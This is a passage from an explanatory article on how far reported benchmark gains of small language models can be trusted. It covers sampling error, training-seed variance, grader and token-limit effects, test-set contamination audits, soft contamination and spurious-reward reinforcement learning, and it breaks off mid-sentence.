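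√(0.943 × 0.057 / 30) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 points.

Running the test 64 times does not necessarily reduce this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (Q + A / K) / n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of runs. Q measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and A measures how much its answers to the same question vary. Increasing the number of runs reduces A / K but does not change Q.

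If VibeThinker always solves some questions and always fails the others, A is zero and the standard error stays at 4.2 points however many times Weibo repeats the test. If the model instead has the same 94.3% chance of solving each question, Q is zero and 64 runs cut the standard error to about 0.5 points. The actual standard error is between these two values.

Code tests seem to be closer to the first extreme. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent LeetCode problems, five times each under two different prompts. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. When they ranked the models, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were too close to separate. They ran the models at a low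 temperature, which makes word choice less random, so repetition would probably help more at VibeThinker's higher temperature.

Q matters to someone who wants to know how good VibeThinker is at contest mathematics, but not to someone who only wants to know how it does on these 30 questions, which the 64 runs measure precisely.

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, would run from about 86% to 103%, but a score cannot exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. An alternative is to resample the questions many times and measure how much the score varies. *STEPS* (2026) did this for an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 77.1% on AIME 2024, and got an interval from 62.7% to 89.4%.

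DeepSeek V3.2 leads VibeThinker on all four of the other mathematics contests, but by no more than 3 points on each. These four results are therefore better evidence that the two models are close than their near-tie on AIME 2026 is.

Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which improves the measurement with little extra work. If both models tend to miss the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores but affects the difference much less. This method requires each model's result on every question, and developers usually publish only the totals.

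### Luck in training

Repeating a test also doesn't show what would happen if the developers repeated the training. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model four times with the same GRPO recipe, changing only the random seed. Two runs ended at 7.7% accuracy and the other two at 43% to 47%. These differences in ability were real, but anyone comparing one run of this recipe with one run of another could easily have credited the wrong method.

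A small gain can survive repeated measurement. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared a new training method, VEPO, with GRPO on six mathematics tests, using three matched training seeds and averaging 32 answers per question. VEPO scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points higher with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter one. These results are fairly convincing evidence of a real gain, although a 2-point gain on a single run of AIME would not have been.

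### Scores from different set-ups

Developers often copy their rivals' scores from other reports, as Weibo did for VibeThinker-3B, so the scores they compare may come from different set-ups. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved some models' scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely words, moved them by up to 8. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points between five computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds.

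Hardware can affect a model's answers because processors round numbers slightly differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces how a tiny rounding difference can change one early word and, as a result, the rest of a long solution, even when the model always picks the most likely next word.

If careless measurement makes the starting model's score too low, the gain from training looks bigger than it is. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in recent reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised ones, and argued that part of the reported gains came from this mistake.

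The program that reads the answers can create an apparent gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a 7-billion-parameter base model ends its solution with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the version trained by reinforcement learning puts the letter B in a formatted answer box. Both answers are right, but a program that looks only in the box marks the base model's answer wrong.

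Lyu scored the outputs of four 7-billion-parameter models and their base models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with marking programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 points with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer in either of two places in the output. About 82% of the apparent gain therefore came from a change of format, which is a clear case of task familiarity.

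This finding has limits. Lyu applied some of the marking programs to tests that the programs' makers do not use them for, and did not reproduce any developer's published score. The effect almost vanished for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe. It was also close to zero on ordinary mathematics questions, where both versions already used the box, so the finding gives little reason to doubt AIME scores.

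### Unequal answer lengths

A model that runs out of tokens before it answers gets no credit, however good its reasoning was. A tight token limit will therefore favour models that write shorter solutions.

Yang split each gain into parts, including "finishing" (answering before the token limit) and "reliability" (being right once finished). At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics solutions. Finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score at those limits across physics and MATH-500.

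Yang then selected the problems on which reinforcement learning had helped models finish more often and score higher within a 4,000-token limit. At that limit, the starting models scored 44% on these problems and the trained models scored 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%, so they could already solve most of the problems when given more room. Writing shorter solutions is useful to anyone who pays by the token, but it is a different improvement from getting better at mathematics.

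Some gains remained at longer limits. In sixteen of the twenty pairs, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics solutions at the limit used in training. Reliability rose in all sixteen, by 3.2 points on average, even though most of these models had seen hardly any physics in reinforcement learning. This result is more favourable than what Hochlehnert and colleagues found, and it comes from a much larger set of questions than AIME. Yang's rule is to compare a model with its starting point at or above the training limit.

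### Extra computation at test time

VibeThinker-3B's highest scores come from Claim-Level Reliability Assessment (CLR), a procedure that uses more computation on each problem without changing the model.

1. The model writes 32 separate solutions to the problem.
2. From each solution it extracts the final answer and five claims on which the solution depends.
3. The model tries to confirm or refute each claim, and gives it a 1 if it holds and a 0 if it fails.
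4. Each solution gets a weight r = (c / 5)⁵, where c is the number of claims that held.
5. The procedure groups solutions with equivalent answers, adds up the weights in each group and submits the answer with the highest total.

The fifth power sharply lowers the weight of solutions with errors. A solution with all five claims sound has a weight of 1, one with four has 0.33, and one with three has 0.08. Suppose 20 solutions give the answer 204 with three sound claims each, and 12 give 113 with four each. The total weights are about 1.6 for 204 and 3.9 for 113, so CLR submits 113, whereas a majority vote would choose 204.

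VibeThinker scored 97.1% on AIME 2026 using CLR, which also raised its HMMT 2025 score from 89.3% to 95.4%. Xu and colleagues averaged these results over eight repetitions of the whole procedure and call them pass@1 because CLR submits one answer. But producing that answer takes 32 full solutions and 160 checks. Comparing it with a rival's single attempt is unfair, since the rival would probably improve with 32 attempts too. Xu and colleagues also give no score for a majority vote over the same solutions, so it is unclear how much checking claims adds.

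### Gains that noise cannot explain

Sampling error and differences in set-up are too small to explain gains of tens of points. SmolLM3, which also has 3 billion parameters, scored 41.0% on AIME 2026, 53 points below VibeThinker. Even under the most pessimistic assumption about the choice of questions, the standard error of that difference is about 10 points. VibeThinker's 28-point lead over Qwen3.5-4B on the 400 questions of IMO-AnswerBench is more than eight standard errors. Differences in set-up might reduce these gaps by several points, perhaps 15 in a bad case, but large gaps would remain.

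VibeThinker's 10-point lead over Qwen3.5-4B on AIME 2026 is less certain, and alone it could be luck. But VibeThinker also leads by 10 to 16 points on three other student contests, so luck is a poor explanation.

Large gains also survived in the standardised tests. OpenThinker2, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked solutions from larger models, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, while the instruction-trained version of its base model scored 12.3%. On AIME 2025 the scores were 41.0% and 7.3%.

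A gain that persists across repeated runs is not necessarily general, or even a real improvement in ability, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it correctly every time. LIMR, another 7-billion-parameter model, beat its base model by 10 points on AIME 2024 but scored 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. More runs of AIME 2024 would have confirmed the 10-point gain without showing that it did not carry over to AIME 2025.

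### What a comparison should report

A reader can't judge a claimed gain without at least the following:

- **The questions:** how many there are, and an interval that allows for the choice of questions. Results for each question are better still, because they allow a paired comparison.
- **The runs:** how many times the model took the test, and the spread between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for a test as small as AIME.
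- **The starting model's score**, which the developers should measure themselves with the same prompt, settings, software and marking program, adjusting only what each model needs to do its best.
- **The token limit**, and the share of answers that each model finished within it.
- **Computation per submitted answer**, with scores from procedures such as CLR in a separate column from single attempts.
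- **The number of training runs**, if the claim is that one training method is better than another.

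## Overlap between training data and test questions

Searching the training data for the test questions is a more direct check for memorised items than repeating the measurement, which cannot expose them. Researchers call test material in training data "contamination" and its removal before training "decontamination".

Test questions can get into training data by accident. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, 2024) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the problems in HumanEval, a popular test in which a model completes short Python functions. Every problem appeared at least 43 times, and half appeared at least 99 times.

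### Three ways to search

The method that takes the least compute looks for runs of words that a training item shares with a test question. It is fast enough to search trillions of words, but it misses questions that have been lightly reworded. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reworded a GSM8K problem, changing its opening from "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and treating the rest in the same way. A search for shared runs of ten words then found no match. Word matching also wrongly flags unrelated questions, such as two algebra questions that share the same four answer options, from "True, True" to "False, True".

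A second method compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two such lists, a and b, the usual measure of closeness is

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Researchers have to choose the similarity above which a pair counts as a match, and no single threshold works for every subject. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

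The third method uses embeddings to find the few training items closest to each test question, then adds a strong language model to judge whether each pair poses the same problem. This method misses any duplicate that the embeddings don't pick out, and its results depend on how the model's instructions define "the same problem".

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on sets of 200 pairs. Half the pairs matched a test question with a reworded version, and half were random. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates with the share of real duplicates that were flagged. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

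| Method | US history question, reworded in English | US history question, translated into Chinese | Python problem, rewritten in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.805 | 0 | 0.774 |
| Embeddings plus a model as judge | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.974 |

The zeros in the first row are partly due to the rewording procedure, which reworded a question again whenever a check such as word matching still flagged the new version. In real training data, reworded questions will sometimes share ten consecutive words with the original. A multilingual embedding model did much better on the Chinese history questions (0.985) but scored only 0.111 on the English ones at the same threshold.

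Developers still rely on word matching. The report on *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, describes a filter that matches runs of eight words and states that this method will not find paraphrased or translated questions. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used a more thorough filter that applied two measures of similarity, then used a model as judge. The filter removed 20,671 examples from the post-training data. Together, these examples matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

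### When the training data is secret

All three methods need the training data, which developers rarely publish. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) checked ten leading models and found that none had disclosed its training data. Outsiders therefore have to look for signs in a model's behaviour that it has seen a question before, such as assigning an unusually high probability to the exact text or completing the question from its opening words. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detection and tested three assumptions behind these methods. On text that the models had seen in pre-training, the methods could do about as badly as random guessing.

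One statistically careful test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to shuffled orders. The published order is arbitrary, so a model that favors it was probably trained on the file. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this test cannot detect paraphrased questions or questions that entered the training data one at a time.

Some leaks are large enough to measure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) rescored four recent base models, giving no credit for any test example it counted as leaked. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over 20 benchmark entries fell from 85.17, the highest of the four, to 68.55, the lowest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. This scoring can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, but the difference between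 the two models' drops is hard to explain without leakage.

### A semantic duplicate

MBPP is a set of short Python exercises for beginners. One exercise is to write a function that finds the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a related exercise in the fine-tuning data of the open model Olmo 3. That exercise is to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch in a list of whole numbers.

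The two exercises share almost no wording, but if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first exercise turns into the second. For example, the string 1001000 becomes the list −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1. Both solutions keep a running total, reset it whenever it falls below zero, and record the highest total reached, which is 4 for this list.

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This definition is broad enough to include what most teachers would consider successful learning. For example, a student might learn the maximum-sum method, which is standard in algorithms courses, and then recognise it in the MBPP exercise.

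### The audit of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They embedded a random 1% of the pre-training text and all of the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test problem, they took 100 training items from the most similar 0.1% of each of five datasets. A language model judged every pair, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had flagged.

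The search found duplicates of every MBPP problem and of 75.9% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The CodeForces figure may be too low, because the search covered only 1% of the pre-training text and the judge missed 30% of one type of CodeForces duplicate.

False positives are a bigger concern for the MBPP figure. When the researchers checked the first judge against their own labels, it accepted about 5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. With 100 candidates for each problem, that error rate alone could give nearly every problem at least one false duplicate. The second check reduces this risk. The judge also accepted about 40% of the MBPP candidates, far more than that error rate would produce, so the finding is probably right.

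The definition of a duplicate matters more. In a sample of the confirmed MBPP pairs, 43% were different problems that the same algorithm solves, as in the maximum-sum example. Among the CodeForces pairs, the share was 63%. Only about 30% of the MBPP pairs and 27% of the CodeForces pairs were copies, paraphrases or translations of the test problem. The audit's count therefore includes both leaked questions and problems that many people would consider ordinary teaching material.

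A duplicated question does not always come with a useful answer. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Bob tries to keep Alice's count low. The fine-tuning data restates the problem almost exactly, but the program in its sample answer chooses Bob's moves to maximize Alice's count.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran published decontamination filters on the confirmed duplicates. The best was OpenAI's filter for GPT-4, which looks for a shared run of 50 characters and removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. No filter removed even 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so some of the easiest copies to catch may have been gone. Even so, word matching cannot rule out soft contamination, and Weibo described a filter of this kind for its VibeThinker models.

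The audit also found that the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning contained direct copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic-grid puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think direct training on the test is the likely reason. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

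### Training on duplicates of half a test

An audit can find duplicates but cannot measure how much they raise a score. To measure this effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three tests in half and trained the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Olmo 3 model on duplicates of the questions in one half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves.

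The first test was the murder-mystery part of MuSR, which has 250 stories with two suspects each. A program builds every MuSR story from a logical skeleton, so the researchers could make semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the old skeletons. In the most altered version, they also changed all the facts about the innocent suspect. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or swapped the categories. For MBPP, they wrote new task descriptions and new Python solutions.

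Each test had a control from a related area. For MuSR, the control was TrueDetective, a harder set of detective puzzles. For ZebraLogic, it was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and for MBPP, it was HumanEval. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Duplicates in training | Before training | Duplicated half | Other half | Control test, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
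| MuSR | Semantic (most altered) | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic (reworded only) | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Results differed across the three tests. On MBPP, exact copies raised the score on the duplicated half by 16.6 points and on the other half by only 2.4, as expected if the model had memorised the copied items. On MuSR, both halves rose by more than 20 points, so the model must have learned something that applied to stories it had never seen in any form. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped both halves somewhat, but semantic duplicates barely helped. Combining all three kinds of change lowered the score to about 28%.

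### Shallow generalization

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for a gain that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Such a gain goes beyond memorised items, because the model improves on questions it has not seen. But the improvement does not carry over to a different test of the same ability, so most of it would count as task familiarity rather than domain skill. The exception is when a model learns a real but very narrow skill.

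In MuSR's murder mysteries, for example, the suspicious facts about a suspect don't affect who the murderer is. A model that learns to ignore them and look for means, motive and opportunity will do better on these mysteries. The same habit could mislead it in a detective story by a human writer, where a suspicious fact may well be a clue.

The flat control score is weaker evidence than it seems that the MuSR gain is shallow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing would score about 24%. A test that hard may not detect a modest improvement in deduction, so the model could have become better at detective stories in general without scoring higher. The ZebraLogic control is a poor match because there is little reason to expect practice on logic grids to help with school science. Half of ZebraLogic was also in Olmo 3's earlier training data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were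 not new to the model.

HumanEval is the best of the three controls, and it shows the opposite result. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. The gain looks like domain skill in basic Python, or at least familiarity with a format the two tests share. But the sample is small. If the runs are treated as independent, the HumanEval gain is a little over two standard errors, and the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP is only about one and a half.

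Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether duplication contributed to the MuSR gain by training the model on the items in Olmo's data that were closest to MuSR without being duplicates. Its score hardly changed. But Olmo's data contains nothing that resembles a MuSR mystery, so this comparison mainly shows that unrelated text doesn't help. A better control would be to train the model on new mysteries from the same story generator, built on skeletons that appear nowhere in the test. This would probably have worked about as well as the original training, since the duplicated half gained no more than the other half. If so, the 20-point gain came from practice on this type of puzzle, with Claude's solutions as a guide, and the overlap between practice stories and test items made no difference.

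A comparison of teachers supports this reading. The model reached about 82% after three passes over solutions written by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 86% to 87% when trained on Claude's.

Shallow generalization also undermines a common defence against the charge of contamination, which is to remove suspected duplicates from a test and score the model again. *IronLLM* (2026) did this for a compact model, found that most scores changed by no more than 2.5 points, and concluded that contamination had little effect. This is fair evidence that memorised questions did not raise the scores much. But if training on some of a test's questions also raises scores on the others, as it did with MuSR, scores on the cleaned test will still be inflated.

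### Duplicates at natural rates

Training only on duplicates is an extreme case. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and reproduced that rate for MuSR. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. A second set contained exact copies instead, and a third contained no duplicates. The table shows accuracy after ten passes over the data, on the duplicated half of the mysteries and on the other half.

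| Base model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7 billion) | 52.5 / 51.0 | 69.4 / 62.4 | 75.5 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 60.4 / 59.0 | 73.6 / 68.9 | 99.2 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 62.3 / 63.3 | 77.6 / 74.7 | 100.0 / 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in all three models. With exact copies, Qwen3.5 beat the clean run by 37.7 points on the duplicated half and by 11.7 points on the other half. The difference of about 26 points is a rough estimate of the gain from memorised items, while the remaining 12 or so came from something that carried over to new mysteries. With semantic duplicates the two gains were 15.3 and 11.4 points, so memorisation accounted for only about 4 points.

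The result for Olmo 3 is less secure than those for the two Qwen models. After five passes, its clean and contaminated versions were level on the unseen half, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Guessing would score 50%, since each story has two suspects.

The researchers took the "natural" duplication rate from MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that versions of them are widespread. Olmo's data contains no duplicates of MuSR, so the true natural rate for that test is zero. For CodeForces, they found only a few duplicates per problem on average. And because they duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, one training example in twenty was a MuSR story. A developer who bought or generated a large set of such puzzles might reach that share, but ordinary web text would not.

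All the models in these experiments had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results apply more directly to small models than to frontier models. The study did not test contest mathematics, so it does not estimate how much soft contamination could raise AIME scores.

### Small models trained on public tests

Memorisation alone leaves a much starker pattern. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) tried to cheat on HELM-lite, a public collection of ten tests. They trained older models, each with between 23 and 220 million parameters, on the test questions and answers from nine of the ten and held out the other.

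A version of BART with 69 million parameters scored 88.5% on MMLU, 98.0% on GSM8K and 93.5% on MATH after training on those tests. These scores were higher than those of every model on the public leaderboard in May 2025, where the best MMLU score was 80.9%. The model scored zero on OpenBookQA, which was held out of its training. T5-small, with 60 million parameters, averaged 87.9% on the tests it had trained on and 5.3% on the one it had not.

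The score of zero on OpenBookQA slightly exaggerates the contrast. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a zero suggests that the scoring program could not parse the answers. Models of this size and age could do little on such tests anyway. The experiment still shows that a model can score well on a leaderboard without the ability being tested.

Other researchers got similar results with larger models. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023), 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on leaked test data beat 65-billion-parameter models on most tasks. Training on reworded questions works nearly as well. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on rephrased GSM8K test questions, which raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 14.6% to 86.7% and the 13-billion-parameter version's from 28.7% to 95.3%. They did not hold out half the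 questions, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from memorisation and how much from practice.

Accidental leaks of test questions probably help small models less than large ones. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pre-trained dozens of models on data that contained varying numbers of copies of the MATH test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. A few stray copies in the pre-training data are therefore a weak explanation for a small model's high score, much weaker than fine-tuning on the same questions many times.

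### When rewritten problems teach a domain

Developers of small models often rewrite seed problems into training questions, as Weibo did. The resulting questions can be hard to classify, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. In a GSM8K test question, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In a GSM8K training question, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both questions require finding the sum of the other two people's current ages.

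The answers differ (50 and 47), so memorising one doesn't help with the other. A model that learned the method from Diane's problem could have learned how to reason about ages, or only a procedure for this one type of puzzle. Either would raise its score equally on a test full of such puzzles.

The source of the seed examples matters most, because rewriting them can hide overlap with the test questions from filters that match words. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test questions in MathInstruct, a public training set. CodeAlpaca, a set of coding exercises generated by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems.

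Matton and colleagues added Evol-Instruct, a popular synthetic coding dataset, to the fine-tuning data of one of Cohere's Command R models. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on LBPP, a set of 161 newly written Python problems, did not change. LBPP is harder, which could explain part of the difference, but the model already solved about a third of the LBPP problems, so it had room to improve.

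Matton and colleagues also suggest that overlap can arise more innocently, because there are only so many short, self-contained programming exercises and a synthetic dataset of 100,000 items may cover most of them. For someone who only needs short exercises solved, it then hardly matters whether the model has memorised them. This argument is much less convincing for olympiad mathematics, where the range of possible problems is far wider.

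Variety among the seeds also affects what a model learns, since training on thousands of rewrites of a few problems mostly teaches it those few problems. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) generated several sets of GSM8K-style problems, using 0.1% to 10% of the seed problems, and fine-tuned a model on each set. Models trained on the less varied sets were less accurate on held-out questions.

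A rewrite can also change the work that a problem requires. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,535 computer tasks from real professional problems. When they extended a task, they checked whether the old solution already met the new requirements, so that each extension required further analysis or building. They filtered out benchmark overlap before fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,852 worked examples. The model improved on all 12 benchmarks, including some that didn't involve terminal tasks like those in its training data. A gain that broad is unlikely to come from copies of one test.

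Many of VibeThinker-3B's training questions are rewritten seeds. The most useful check would be to compare the original seeds with the test questions, using a judge as well as word matching. Weibo could then repeat the training without the matching seeds. If the AIME score did not drop, soft contamination through the seeds could not explain it.

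## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new skill or brings out what was there

Filtering the training questions does not remove test questions that were in the base model's pre-training data. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it generates itself, so a higher score afterwards could come from new skill, or from skills and memorised answers that the base model already had but rarely used.

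A strange result made it hard to dismiss the possibility that reinforcement learning brings out skill a model already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They kept the training questions the same and changed only the reward rule. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Which answers earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
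|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Answers matching that most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required answer box | 13.8 |

Training on a single question with its correct answer, a method from another team, gave 26.0 points.

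Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so they cannot have taught the model any, and they can serve as a control. On this model and this test, training with correct rewards led to a score only 7.7 points higher than training with random ones.

Other model families responded differently. Two 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved markedly only when the rewards were correct. Random and wrong rewards mostly had little effect on Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, or made them worse. Many RLVR papers had tested their methods only on Qwen models, and Shao and colleagues warn against relying on a single family. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B responded to random rewards more slowly than the 7-billion-parameter version, and gained only 4.9 points from them on the AMC contests. Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models retain more from pre-training that the rewards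 can bring out.

### Python, chat templates and clipping

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions. It could not run the code, so it made up the output, yet it still got 60.9% of its answers right when it used code, compared with 28.0% when it didn't. After training with random or wrong rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its solutions. Averaged over the different rewards, questions on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58% of the accuracy gain, and for 79% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

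A prompt can produce much of the same change. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Code explains only part of the gains. The box reward stopped working when the researchers withheld it from answers containing Python, as expected. But the wrong-answer reward raised MATH-500 scores as much with this restriction as without it.

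The starting score was also too low. A chat template is a set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, and a base model has not been trained on it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. Random rewards had brought Shao and colleagues' model to 70.8%, so that training raised the score about as much as removing the template did. Correct rewards brought it to 78.5%, a gain of about 6 points over the untrained model without the template, rather than 29. Chandak and colleagues argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

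It remains odd that random rewards push the model in any consistent direction. GRPO's advantages average zero, so a good answer is as likely to lose as to gain. Shao and colleagues trace the drift to clipping, which is GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the model. Wu and colleagues give an example with a limit of 20% either way:

- A word with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. If random updates carry it past either limit, clipping cancels any further push outward but allows pushes back. The word stays near 0.5.
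- A word with a probability of 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit ever takes effect, and every correction is upward.

Clipping makes words that the model already strongly favoured even more likely. When Shao and colleagues switched it off, scores rose or fell by chance from run to run. In February 2026 they revised their paper to make clipping the main explanation, and they now state that such gains do not reflect real improvements in capability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices.

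### Completing a question from its opening

Clipping explains why training strengthens what a model already tends to produce, but not why those answers were so often correct on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues considered whether Qwen was good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training, or whether it had memorised the test.

To distinguish them, they gave each model the first part of a test question and let it continue. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given those words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then solved it correctly, getting 7. Llama 3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

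The table shows how often four base models reproduced the rest of a question word for word after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test (exact completions, %) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 32.0 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 41.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

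Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 questions when given only 60% of the text. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, it did so for 2%. These models' pre-training data almost certainly included much of MATH-500, because mathematical skill alone would not let a model work out the missing part of a question.

The test can wrongly suggest contamination, because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17% of the AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed 10%, although the contest took place after both models were released. The test can also miss contamination in a finished model. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions, but the version Alibaba trained further as an assistant completed only 5.8%. A test of VibeThinker-3B would therefore need to include its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

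Memorisation also increased with size. The Qwen3 base models completed 21.8% of MATH-500 questions at 4 billion parameters, 32.0% at 8 billion and 43.6% at 14 billion. A very small model may have less memorised material to bring out, which fits Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's weak response to random rewards.

### Training on questions that nobody had seen

Wu and colleagues then repeated the reward experiment on new questions. Their program, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from the whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, and did the same with ten-step problems.

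The answers have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive. The team gave partial credit instead. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one,

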